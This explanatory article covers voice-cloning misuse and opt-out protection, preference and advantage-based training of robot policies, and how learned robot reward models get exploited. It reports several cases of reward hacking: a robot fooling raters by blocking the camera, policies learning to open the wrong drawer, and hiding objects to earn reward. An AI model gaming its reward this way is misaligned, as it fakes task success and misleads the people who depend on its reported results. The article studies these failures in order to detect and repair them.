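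More convincing emotion in generated speech improves an audiobook, but it would also help a fraudster imitate a terrified relative asking for money. An emotion classifier can give both recordings the same high score because it receives only the sound. Its score therefore doesn't reflect harm to third parties, such as the person who answers the fraudster's call.

A phone call impersonating a relative would be more convincing in that relative's own voice. According to *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), current generators can clone a voice from a three-second sample. Some people want their voice cloned, such as a patient who is losing the ability to speak or an actor who has licensed their voice. Higher speaker similarity makes the product better for them, but it also makes imitations of people who never agreed more effective.

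Speaker similarity can't distinguish cloning with consent from cloning without it, because it only compares two recordings. A more accurate score wouldn't help. The flat call-centre voice came from a score that left out something listeners could hear, but a cloned voice can sound exactly like the speaker, as it's supposed to, and still wrong that person. Generators are already very good at matching voices. On the Chinese test, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS reached a similarity of 0.847 to the sample voices, compared with 0.775 for real recordings, perhaps partly because it also copies the sound of the room and microphone.

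The results tables in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) mark higher similarity as better for ordinary speakers and lower similarity as better for people who have opted out. The paper's method, TruS, compares the generator's internal activity for an opted-out voice with the average for 30 other speakers, and removes much of what is distinctive about that voice while the generator runs. Similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for people in the generator's training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for people outside it. For the second group, the word error rate rose from 2.03% to 3.26%.

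Lee and colleagues don't test whether friends or relatives would still recognize a voice at 0.48. An older method got as low as 0.106, but it ruined the generator's ability to copy people who hadn't opted out. TruS leaves other voices alone and needs only one recording of each person who objects. But it protects only people who know to ask. It also doesn't change the generator's weights, so anyone running their own copy of the generator can leave TruS out.

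## How is a robot policy trained on preferences?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human choices to train simulated robots as well as agents that played Atari games. They wanted to teach behaviour that is hard to demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot, which a person cannot act out with their own body.

The robot started with random movements. From time to time, a person watched two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. (They could also call it a tie or skip the pair.) The reward model kept learning from these choices while the robot trained. It scored every moment of a clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula compared the totals:

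P(clip A beats clip B) = σ(sum of scores in A − sum of scores in B)

People compared whole clips, but the result was a score for each moment. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning on the true reward. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. The backflip needed about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. But the comparisons had to continue throughout training. When they were all collected at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not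 to score any, which led to very long rallies.

The backflip also took about 70 hours of practice, which the simulator ran much faster than real time. A real robot would need the full 70 hours of random movements and falls, and might break before finishing.

### Why training starts with demonstrations

Developers now usually avoid the random phase by first training a vision-language-action model (VLA) to imitate the movements of a person operating the robot by remote control. This also makes later feedback more useful, since it's hard to learn much from comparing attempts that all fail completely.

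Imitation alone rarely makes a robot reliable. The robotics company Physical Intelligence writes in *π∗0.6* (2025) that demonstrations can easily get a robot to succeed half of the time, but not every time, because errors compound. Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left and tilts a cup. No operator tilted the cup like that in the demonstrations, so the camera image is unfamiliar and the next movement is more likely to be wrong, perhaps by more than a centimetre. Small mistakes can be corrected, but a policy trained only on good attempts hasn't learned how.

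Demonstrations can also mix different aims. If one operator works quickly and another keeps well away from obstacles, the policy imitates a blend of the two. Feedback on the robot's own attempts can help with both problems because it covers the situations the robot gets into and can favour one aim over another.

### GRAPE: DPO on whole attempts

In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to OpenVLA, an open VLA with seven billion parameters. They first trained it on 320 demonstrations of a real robot arm moving objects, pressing buttons and knocking things over. The robot then tried each of 15 tasks five times. For each task, a program ranked the five attempts and made the best the winner and the worst the loser. The 75 attempts produced 15 pairs for training.

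OpenVLA outputs its movements as tokens, so their probabilities are as easy to compute as those of text. A rollout also depends on how the world responds, such as whether a grape rolls away when the gripper touches it, and nobody knows those probabilities. But they are the same for the policy and the reference policy, so they cancel. This leaves a sum over the movements:

log(π(rollout) / π₀(rollout)) = Σ_t log(π(a_t | o_t) / π₀(a_t | o_t))

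Here o_t is what the robot observes at step t, and a_t is the movement it makes. The loss is the usual DPO loss, computed with these sums for the winner and the loser.

Small changes in the probability of each movement add up over a long rollout. Suppose both rollouts have 100 movements, and training has made each of the winner's movements 5% more likely and each of the loser's 5% less likely. The two sums then differ by about 10, and with β at 0.1 the model gives the winner a 73% chance of beating the loser.

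The drawback is that the loss pushes every movement in a rollout in the same direction. If the losing attempt picks up the grape perfectly and then misses the bowl, training makes that grasp less likely too. Other pairs may correct this, but with only 15 pairs there are few chances for that to happen.

### Preferences from written costs

The ranking comes from a formula:

score = 2 · success + 0.01 · cost score + 0.01 · log-probability of the rollout

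Success is recorded as 1 and failure as 0. The log-probability is the one the policy assigns to the attempt, on the theory that a good attempt should score well with both an outside judge and the policy itself.

The cost score is based on short programs called cost functions. A vision-language model splits the task into stages, such as grasping the grape, moving it to the bowl and dropping it. Other vision models locate the relevant objects, and GPT-4o writes the cost functions for each stage. One function measures the distance between the gripper and the grape. Another, for safety, adds a cost whenever the gripper gets too close to an obstacle. The cost score is exp(−total cost), so a lower total cost gives a rollout a higher score. Developers can change what the robot learns by asking for different functions, although the functions can contain mistakes.

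Zhang and colleagues chose the criteria, GPT-4o turned them into code, and a program ranked the rollouts, so nobody compared two of them and said which they preferred.

It's hard to tell how much the written costs contributed. In the published examples the costs are never negative, so the cost score is at most 1 and adds at most 0.01 to the total, while success adds 2. Yet leaving out the cost score lowered average success in simulation from 43.1% to 36.8%. Pairing a random success with a random failure gave only 34.6%, and imitation gave 29.5%. The finer ranking apparently matters, but it's unclear from the formula why such a small term would have such a large effect.

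After training the policy on the first pairs, Zhang and colleagues had it make new attempts, ranked those, and trained it again. The policy scored 43.1%, 44.8% and 44.9% in simulation after the first, second and third rounds, so nearly all of the improvement came from the first round.

Each method was tested on the real robot with 30 tasks and ten attempts per task. Many of the tasks had unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or instructions. GRAPE succeeded in 50.3% of attempts, compared with 39.3% for DPO applied to separate steps and 32.3% for imitation. GRAPE's 11-point lead over DPO is probably not just luck, given 300 attempts per method, but a robot that fails about half of its attempts is still far from useful.

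They also trained versions with different aims. These are the real-robot results:

| Training | Collision rate | Average steps | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 53.3% | 142 | 34.6% |
| GRAPE for task completion | 38.6% | 132 | 58.5% |
| GRAPE for efficiency | 58.5% | 126 | 51.7% |
| GRAPE for safety | 29.8% | 146 | 54.3% |

The written costs changed the robot's behaviour in the intended directions. The efficiency version was the quickest, but it collided more often than the imitation policy. On the real robot, training for task completion lowered the collision rate by almost 15 points, well over half the reduction achieved by the safety version, presumably because a robot that grasps things properly hits fewer of them. In simulation, most of the reduction came from the safety costs. The collision rate was 66.5% with imitation, 59.5% with training for task completion and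 46.0% with training for safety. The paper's headline figure, a 37.44% reduction, matches the average of the relative reductions on the real robot and in simulation. A 30% collision rate is still far too high for a home, which is one reason to treat safety as a constraint instead of one of several scores.

### RECAP: labels, corrections and a value function

GRAPE requires computing the probability of each movement. Many newer VLAs generate movements by flow matching, like recent image generators, which leaves no usable formula for this probability. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Physical Intelligence's announcement, describes a method that works without the probability, called RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies").

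The starting model had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. For each new task, such as making espresso, the researchers added demonstrations of that task and then let the robots practise. People labelled every attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert watched and took over by remote control when the robot made a mistake.

The labels trained a value function, a separate model that predicts how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as extremely long ones. A movement's advantage measures how much faster or slower things went than the value function had predicted:

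advantage = steps remaining now − steps remaining 50 steps later − 50

If the value function predicts 1,000 remaining steps now and 900 after the next 50, the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the advantage is +50. If the robot fumbles and the prediction is still 1,000 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −50.

This addresses the problem that GRAPE's loss would penalize a perfect grasp if a later step failed. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that can't insert a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine. The robot may have made the mistake earlier, when it picked up the portafilter at the wrong angle. A good value function predicts a worse outcome as soon as that happens, so the bad grasp gets a low advantage, while a good grasp followed by a later mistake keeps its high advantage.

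Next, a program marks each movement in the data with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The researchers usually set the cut-off so that about 40% of the robot's own data counted as positive, rather than exactly at the average. For folding T-shirts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they used about 10%. Corrections by the expert always counted as positive. The policy then learns to imitate all the data, good and bad, with the mark as part of its input. When the robot is in use, the input always contains the positive mark.

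Suppose the robot grasps the portafilter straight 30% of the time and at a bad angle 70% of the time. If 80% of the straight grasps and 20% of the angled ones have a positive mark, then 38% of all grasps are positive. By Bayes' rule, the share of straight grasps among the positive ones is

0.30 · 0.80 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

Asking for a positive advantage therefore more than doubles the share of straight grasps. The new probability of an action is its old probability times a factor that is larger for better actions, as in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Developers can strengthen the effect at run time, but Amin and colleagues found that strengthening it too much can lead to overly aggressive motions.

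### Avoiding likelihood ratios

PPO, GRPO and DPO all compare the probability of an action under the new policy with its probability under an older one. RECAP doesn't compute this ratio. It trains the policy by ordinary imitation with one extra input, so it needs only the standard flow-matching loss. It can also reuse old data, including demonstrations and attempts by earlier versions of the policy. PPO and GRPO normally need fresh attempts after every few updates, which are much harder to collect on a robot than in a simulator.

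Amin and colleagues tested two alternatives to RECAP on folding T-shirts and shorts, using the same data. A version of PPO that estimated the ratio from denoising errors was stable only with a very small limit on each update, and it performed poorly. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates good movements more strongly than bad ones, reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot was slow. RECAP folded by far the most clothes per hour. The comparison is fair for robots that can't constantly collect new data, but it isn't much evidence against PPO in a fast simulator.

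### Espresso, laundry and boxes

RECAP more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and folding varied laundry. The baseline was the same model after it had trained on demonstrations of the task but before it had practiced, so the improvement came from the practice and corrections. Success rates were above 90% on every main task except varied laundry. An espresso counted as a success only if the robot finished within 200 seconds and didn't drop the portafilter or spill the coffee. In a longer run, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

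The success rate for folding T-shirts was already close to its maximum, but two rounds of practice without corrections raised throughput by 50%. When the task was assembling cardboard boxes, throughput fell after the first round but was about twice its original level after the second.

Another experiment tried to remove a single mistake. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where it often got this wrong, and after two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the paper's main text, this came from reinforcement learning without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment, so it's unclear how much the experts contributed.

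### From RECAP to its successors

Several 2026 projects build on RECAP or try to improve on it. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) adds a model that predicts future states and their value. *WCM* (2026) uses both RECAP and AWR on real robots, because constantly collecting new attempts is slow and risks damaging the arm.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea of marking good and bad data to a general model, whereas RECAP trained a separate specialist for each task. According to the technology news site The Decoder, in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7's training data included notes on the quality and speed of each attempt, so the developers could keep slow and failed attempts in the data. The single model matched the RECAP specialists at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. This suggests that one robot model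 can have several well-practised skills, though it doesn't show that practice has become unnecessary.

Other methods focus on the few moments in a task that need millimetre precision. Physical Intelligence says its *RL Token* (2026) method speeds up precise tasks with a few hours of data. *BEE* (2026) accounts for the fact that experts can be clumsy or inconsistent, whereas RECAP treats every correction as a good movement to copy. *BEE* trains a model to predict how a person would correct a proposed movement and how consistent that correction would be in each direction. If people inserting a plug always correct its sideways position in the same way but disagree about its height, the policy must stay close to the sideways correction but can experiment with the height.

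*BEE* reports an average of 91.2%, compared with 57.5% for RLT (apparently the RL Token method) and 42.1% for another competitor. It also needed the fewest interventions on all three real-world tasks. These figures come from the project that introduced *BEE*, but the gap is large and supports the idea that copying corrections exactly wastes some of the information they contain.

### What feedback costs on a real robot

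In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for their Atari experiments cost about $36 in human time at the US minimum wage, while computing cost about $25. Robot experiments add the cost of running the attempts. The table shows what some of these experiments needed after any initial demonstrations.

| Experiment | Human feedback | Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backflip (2017) | About 900 comparisons, under an hour | About 70 hours, simulated |
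| GRAPE, real robot | No comparisons | 75 attempts in the first round |
| RECAP, T-shirts and shorts | 300 success labels per round | 300 attempts per round on four robots |
| RECAP, espresso | 843 success labels, with corrections in 429 attempts | 843 attempts |

The tasks are too different for this to show which kind of feedback is most efficient, but it does show where the effort goes.

People can compare short clips quickly, but a two-second clip of a robot making espresso may not show whether the coffee will turn out well. They would have to judge the grasp without seeing whether the portafilter fitted later. Watching two full attempts of 200 seconds each takes almost seven minutes, so 900 such comparisons would take 100 hours.

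A success label needs only one judgment per attempt, and often someone has to be there anyway to put the T-shirt back in the basket. Amin and colleagues still list labelling, corrections and resetting the scene as human work they would like to automate. Robot time is the larger burden. Each round of box assembly used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. At ten minutes each, that is 160 hours of robot time, or more than two days on each of three robots. A label also doesn't show which of several thousand movements caused a failure, so the value function has to estimate that from many attempts.

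Corrections give much more information, because they show a better movement at the moment the robot needs it. They also require the most human attention, because an expert who can operate the robot well has to watch the whole attempt and recognize mistakes in time. Corrections work best for large mistakes and are less useful for improving speed. Once the T-shirt policy was nearly as fast as the expert, Amin and colleagues found it hard to give helpful corrections. It makes sense to use corrections when the robot keeps getting stuck and success labels when it mostly needs practice.

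Written cost functions avoid most of the human work per attempt, which makes them attractive when robot time is scarce. People instead have to check that the functions measure the right thing. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written functions with a learned model, which picks the winner by how well a robot's description of its next step matches its movements. This method trains the robot's descriptions, not its movements.

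### When is it a human preference?

Amin and colleagues describe GRAPE as learning "from human preferences", which is misleading. A person's values shaped the result, since someone decided that collisions were bad, but that is true of any reward formula an engineer writes, and nobody would normally call such a formula a preference dataset. "Preference optimization" is still a fair name for the training method, because the DPO loss needs only a winner and a loser, regardless of who or what picked them.

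The term fits the 2017 experiments much better, because people did choose between two behaviours. Even there, the contractors followed a short description of each task, so they were mostly judging progress towards somebody else's goal. They could also judge only what the clips showed. The researchers removed the original reward formulas' penalty for large forces in the joints because people can't see such forces in a video. In another experiment, a robot put its gripper between the camera and an object, and the raters thought it was grasping the object.

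RECAP learns from human feedback in the form of success labels and corrections, but not from preferences between two attempts. The raters applied set criteria, such as a correctly folded shirt on the right stack within the time limit. The preference for speed comes entirely from a rule in the reward that subtracts one point for every step. That makes sense in a factory, but in a home, some people might happily wait longer for their laundry if the robot moved slowly around their children, and RECAP's training doesn't include a way to collect that preference.

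## What do robot reward models reward by mistake?

Training a robot with success labels requires a person to judge every attempt, as people did 843 times in the espresso experiment. Developers would like a robot reward model to do this instead. The model takes camera images and the written instruction and scores what the robot did. One model can score many tasks, so nobody has to write a new formula for each. But it may give a high score for something that usually accompanies success, such as a drawer sliding open, even when it's the wrong drawer.

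### What the score stands for

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted 114 methods by the question their output answers in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey:

| Type | Question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | RoboReward grades a finished attempt from 1 to 5 |
| Absolute progress | How far along is the task? | ProcVLM gives a value between 0 and 1 |
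| Relative | Which state or attempt is better? | Robo-Dopamine gives the change between two states, which can be negative |
| Temporal value | How much time or reward is still to come? | RynnValue estimates the seconds to completion |
| Hybrid | Several of these | Robometer gives progress, success and a preference between two attempts |

RECAP's value function, which predicts the remaining steps, belongs to the temporal value group.

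The difference between a progress score and an expected return matters most when something goes wrong. If a robot puts some books back on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over, its progress score should drop to zero. Its expected return can stay fairly high, because the robot may well pick the books up again. Developers who treat the two as interchangeable could stop a robot that was about to recover, or reward it for work it has just undone.

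### Testing reward models on real failures

Liang and colleagues also built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when a robot completed or undid each part of a task, and whether each camera showed enough to tell. The researchers then tested 27 evaluators, including 19 specialized models and seven general vision-language models.

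The best evaluators are good at comparing finished attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85% of tasks, compared with 44% for a random choice. When the researchers kept only the top-scoring tenth of all attempts, 100% of Robometer's selection were full successes, compared with 93% of RoboReward's and 47% of a random selection.

Scores during an attempt are much less reliable. The researchers examined 17,381 one-second steps in which the state of the task changed, of which 1,702 were setbacks. GPT-6.1 Sol caught 24% of the setbacks when it received the whole video, and 74% of the setbacks it reported were real. When it compared two frames at a time, it caught 36%, but only 33% of the setbacks it reported were real. No other single-camera model did better on the usual combination of these two measures. In a video where a robot knocked over a bookshelf,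 two of the nine evaluators that the researchers plotted gave a higher score at the end than before the accident.

Misplaced objects were especially hard to detect. A dropped object looks like a setback, but a robot can put an object in the wrong place with a good grasp, a smooth movement and a careful release. On 54 such cases, the general models reported setbacks hardly more often than elsewhere, and no specialized evaluator that used a single camera detected more than half.

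A common older test would miss these problems because it only checks whether scores rise over time in videos of successful attempts, so a model that simply tracked elapsed time would get a perfect result. RoboReward had a correlation of 0.81 on this test but detected only 4% of the setbacks, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

An evaluator like that can still be useful for picking the best of ten recordings, but training a robot on its scores is riskier.

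### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied what such training does. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it pulled the upper drawer further open instead. Most of the remaining attempts achieved little.

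The researchers trained this policy with PPO, using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward. They also trained it on RoboReward's grade, on Robometer's own published training recipe, and on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
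| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last change in wrong-drawer openings is within the margin of error, so training on true completion raised only success. Training on the learned rewards raised both success and wrong-drawer openings. Both rose in all five Robometer runs, and in three more that the researchers did later on another machine.

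They then ran some of the policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 attempts for each reward. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts. This rose to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. The 14-point gap in wrong-drawer openings between the two rewards is very unlikely to be due to chance, though its exact size is uncertain, with a margin of error of about ten points.

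### Why the usual checks pass

Before trusting a reward model, developers usually check that it separates successes from failures and that task success rises during training. Robometer passes both checks here.

The standard measure of separation is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. For the starting policy's attempts, this was 0.850, which looks good. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer openings, it was 0.539, hardly better than a coin flip. Only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-drawer openings. The other 352 were much easier to recognize, with a value of 0.914, and they dominate the total:

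0.17 · 0.539 + 0.83 · 0.914 ≈ 0.85

The researchers tested how much Robometer's scores depend on the instruction by scoring the same videos again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", videos in which the robot had successfully opened the middle drawer scored 0.75 on average, while those in which it had opened the upper drawer by mistake scored 0.60. So the scores depend on whether the instruction is to open a drawer, but depend little on which drawer it names.

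Success did increase, so the other check passes too. In another set of runs, with a different starting policy, the researchers compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Among the attempts that had achieved little before training, 302 succeeded afterward and 189 opened the wrong drawer.

### Which mistakes grow

Luo and colleagues explain this with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If the penalty's strength β is large, so that training changes the policy only a little, the share of any kind of outcome changes by roughly

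relative change ≈ (average score of that outcome − average score of all attempts) / β

On the drawer task, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer openings 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. With β at 2, successes would become about 16% more common and wrong-drawer openings about 15%. Wrong-drawer openings would increase even though they score slightly below successes, because they score above the many weak attempts they can replace. The look-alikes in the earlier worked example grew in the same way, by replacing plain failures.

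The stronger the optimization, the more its result depends on which attempts score highest. Luo and colleagues also trained a policy that could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns, in a drawer layout where Robometer tended to score opening the wrong drawer above opening the right one. In one GRPO run, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. Here the developers would have seen the problem in the falling success rate.

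The average over all attempts is the right comparison only if a mistake can take the place of any other attempt. In a second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red beside it. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. If training makes it favour one position, it more often stacks whichever cube is in that position and less often stacks the other. Wrong and correct stacks therefore replace each other, so the rule compares their scores directly.

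Robometer happened to give higher scores to cubes from the second position, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues used this to predict the result before training:

| Position of the red target | Average score, correct stacks | Average score, wrong stacks | Prediction | Wrong stacks before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.55 | 0.67 | More wrong stacks | 20% → 69% |
| Second | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

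The same reward model taught the robot the right task or the wrong one depending on which positions the two cubes were in. With the target in the second position, success rose to 88%. With the target in the first position, the reward model taught the robot to build the wrong stacks. Training on true success instead removed them, so the task itself wasn't the obstacle.

The researchers also predicted the result of training that mixed the near-red decoy with a blue one, again with the target in the first position. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube very low scores, and the policy chose one position for both decoys, so they predicted that wrong stacks would not increase. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to 0%. Applying the formula to each decoy separately would have given the wrong answer for the near-red one. That makes the correct prediction more impressive, but it also means the rule requires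 knowing which outcomes compete.

The rule got the direction right in all nine studies, and seven of those results were predicted in advance. Checking it takes 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But people first have to think of "wrong drawer" as a kind of failure and label the attempts accordingly, so a mistake nobody has thought of would be counted with the other failures.

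### Putting the other drawers back

Stopping training earlier or using a stronger KL penalty wouldn't solve the problem. Wrong-drawer openings increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so either change would mainly reduce successes along with mistakes.

Luo and colleagues changed the images instead. After each simulated attempt, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, re-renders the images and sends them to Robometer. If the robot wrongly pulled the upper drawer, the new images show the arm's movement but leave the drawers in their original positions. The average score for opening the wrong drawer fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes barely changed (0.64 to 0.61).

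Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking placement where Robometer had done badly, wrong stacks fell from 20% to 0% and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts.

Rendering the pictures again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. Nearly all successful attempts also nudged another drawer, and training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

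The repair needs a simulator, though developers can use the resulting policy on a real robot. It also removes side effects from the pictures that Robometer scores. If the robot opened the right drawer but knocked a glass off the cabinet, the pictures would show the glass back in its place.

### Exploited rewards and weak rewards

The drawer policy already succeeded some of the time. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *SOLE-R1*. Their robots started with random movements and learned only from a reward model's scores. The team's own model, also called SOLE-R1, has eight billion parameters and, at each step, writes a short explanation of what has changed before estimating the progress so far.

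The researchers used 40 tasks, most in simulation and a few on a real robot. With SOLE-R1 as the reward, robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks. With GPT-5 they did so on 7, and with Gemini on 5.

Most of the failures with GPT-5 and Gemini came from exploited rewards, where the predicted score is high but the robot doesn't do the task. For instance, both models sometimes mistook an object hidden from the camera for one that the robot had lifted, so the policy could earn reward by hiding the object from the camera. Most of SOLE-R1's failures came from weak rewards, where the score stays low or fluctuates without a clear pattern. The robot may then hover near an object or tap a handle repeatedly without learning what to do next.

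A manual review of 100 attempts fits this. The table shows the main error in each model's scoring:

| Error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported a success that hadn't happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Couldn't resolve the state of a partly hidden object | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Took closeness or alignment for progress | 15% | 18% | 20% |
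| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

Although the percentages are rough because the 100 attempts cover all the models, the difference in false successes is large. A weak reward wastes robot time, but the flat score shows developers that something is wrong. When a policy exploits the reward, training can look successful until someone watches the robot.

Reducing one problem can easily cause the other. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that learned to collect more and more predicted reward on a nut-assembly task without ever completing it. They had a second model rewrite the instruction given to the reward model, using a few demonstrations to test each new version. The search maximizes

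share of unfinished states correctly rejected + 0.01 · share of successes correctly recognized

Because successes carry a tiny weight, the score depends almost entirely on avoiding false rewards. An instruction that makes the model always answer "no" therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, even though a policy can't learn anything from it. The search rarely recovers once it finds such an instruction, so the researchers run the search several times and keep the best result. They report that the improved instructions helped robots learn both in simulation and on a real arm.

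SOLE-R1's advantage over GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may not hold against newer models. On RRM-Bench-1K, the agreement between final scores and actual completion was 0.70 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for SOLE-R1, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But the benchmark uses recorded videos, so it doesn't measure which model's scores would be harder for a policy to exploit.

### Missing failures

In *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reward models give rewards that are too high because their training data includes too few robot failures. Researchers often discard recordings of failures because they want good demonstrations for robots to imitate.

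Three reward models' rankings of real robot attempts agreed with people's rankings on 72% to 77% of pairs when the task was picking up and placing objects. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement was in the low to mid 60s for pouring and turning objects, and only 52% to 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

On harder tasks, an attempt can more easily seem to be going well when it isn't. In one video from the researchers' own laboratory, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot hit the bowl, but all three reward models still gave the attempt high scores.

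Tian and colleagues then gave one of the models, a version of GPT-5 with a special prompt, examples of failures on the tasks it had to score. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but not on the hardest ones. Adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt improved agreement by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. To get these scores, the researchers sampled ten sets from the model itself for a pair of attempts and kept one that ranked the pair as a person had.

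This gain is encouraging because it took only a few examples and no retraining. But the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain could be smaller on a new task. Schroeder and colleagues' results also support the argument. When they removed simulated failures from SOLE-R1's training data and kept only expert videos, some with parts played backwards, its rewards became much easier to exploit. A reversed video can teach a model that progress may be undone, but it doesn't show the many ways a robot fails.

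Training on more failures isn't enough if they are the wrong kind. Robometer's training data included failed attempts among more than a million recordings, yet it failed to distinguish between the drawers. VLAC-Cut, which was trained on failures and recoveries, was the best specialized single-camera model at detecting setbacks on RRM-Bench-1K. But it gave a score typical of success to half of the failed attempts that looked right and had no effect, or that used the wrong object or place. Luo and colleagues recommend training on examples where a robot does the right action to the wrong object, which would directly target the drawer mistake.

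### Missing views

Tian and colleagues argue that people can judge these attempts without measurements of force or touch, which cameras don't provide. This is a good reason to think that missing information isn't the main problem in the failures they studied, which a person can see. The argument doesn't apply when the camera doesn't show the result at all.

More than a third of the videos in RRM-Bench-1K show only partial or insufficient evidence for judging the task. Liang and colleagues found that nearly every model did worse on these views than on a clear view of the same attempt. In 22 videos with no evidence of the task, six of the seven general models still scored 55% to 99% of steps as progress when they compared two frames at a time.

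The prompt for those comparisons allowed only "better" or "worse" as an answer, with no option for "can't tell". When the models received a whole video and could repeat a score, they kept it nearly constant, which is reasonable when a model can't detect a change. A reward model needs an explicit option to abstain, because a low score for a success it failed to detect would teach the robot to avoid the behavior that succeeded.

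More cameras also help. Three synchronized views raised GPT-6.1 Sol's combined score for detecting setbacks from 0.35 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect. For several specialized models, a poor view plus two others worked better than one clear view.

Better reward models will probably remove many of today's mistakes, since the strongest already make far fewer than the weakest. Making them larger seems less promising, because larger versions of the same specialized model scored about the same as smaller ones. No model can reliably judge a result that the images don't show, so some of the improvement has to come from better camera placement.

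GPT-6.1 Sol gave success-level scores to only two of the 34 failures that looked right but had no effect or used the wrong object or place. That is accurate enough for sorting recordings, but if a policy can repeat either of those two failures, training it to maximize the score could make that failure common.

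## What does it take for a robot to be safe as well as successful?

A robot can put a bowl on a shelf as asked but knock a glass off the table on the way. It can also do a harmful task well, such as carefully handing a knife to a baby. A good enough success check would catch a failed attempt, such as opening the wrong drawer, but even a perfect one would count both of these cases as successes because the robot did what the instruction asked.

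### Dangerous ways to succeed

Most robot benchmarks record only whether the robot reached its goal in time. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, kept two popular simulated benchmarks unchanged and also measured what the robot did along the way. They used eight checks, three of which concern contact force:

| What the check measures | Limit | Basis for the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
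| Contact force (three checks) | 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20 kg suitcase | ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people |
| Movement of an object the robot should leave alone | 5 mm | The difference between touching and pushing |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° | A cautious sign that a drink might spill |
| Slip of a held object | 2 cm | An early sign of a drop |
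| Torque in the arm's joints | 87 newton-metres | The robot arm's hardware limit |
| Contact between parts of the arm | None | The shape of the arm |

They fixed these limits before evaluating any policy, and each check applies only to tasks where it makes sense. For instance, the task of putting a wine bottle in a rack has no tilt limit because it requires tilting the bottle by about 60°.

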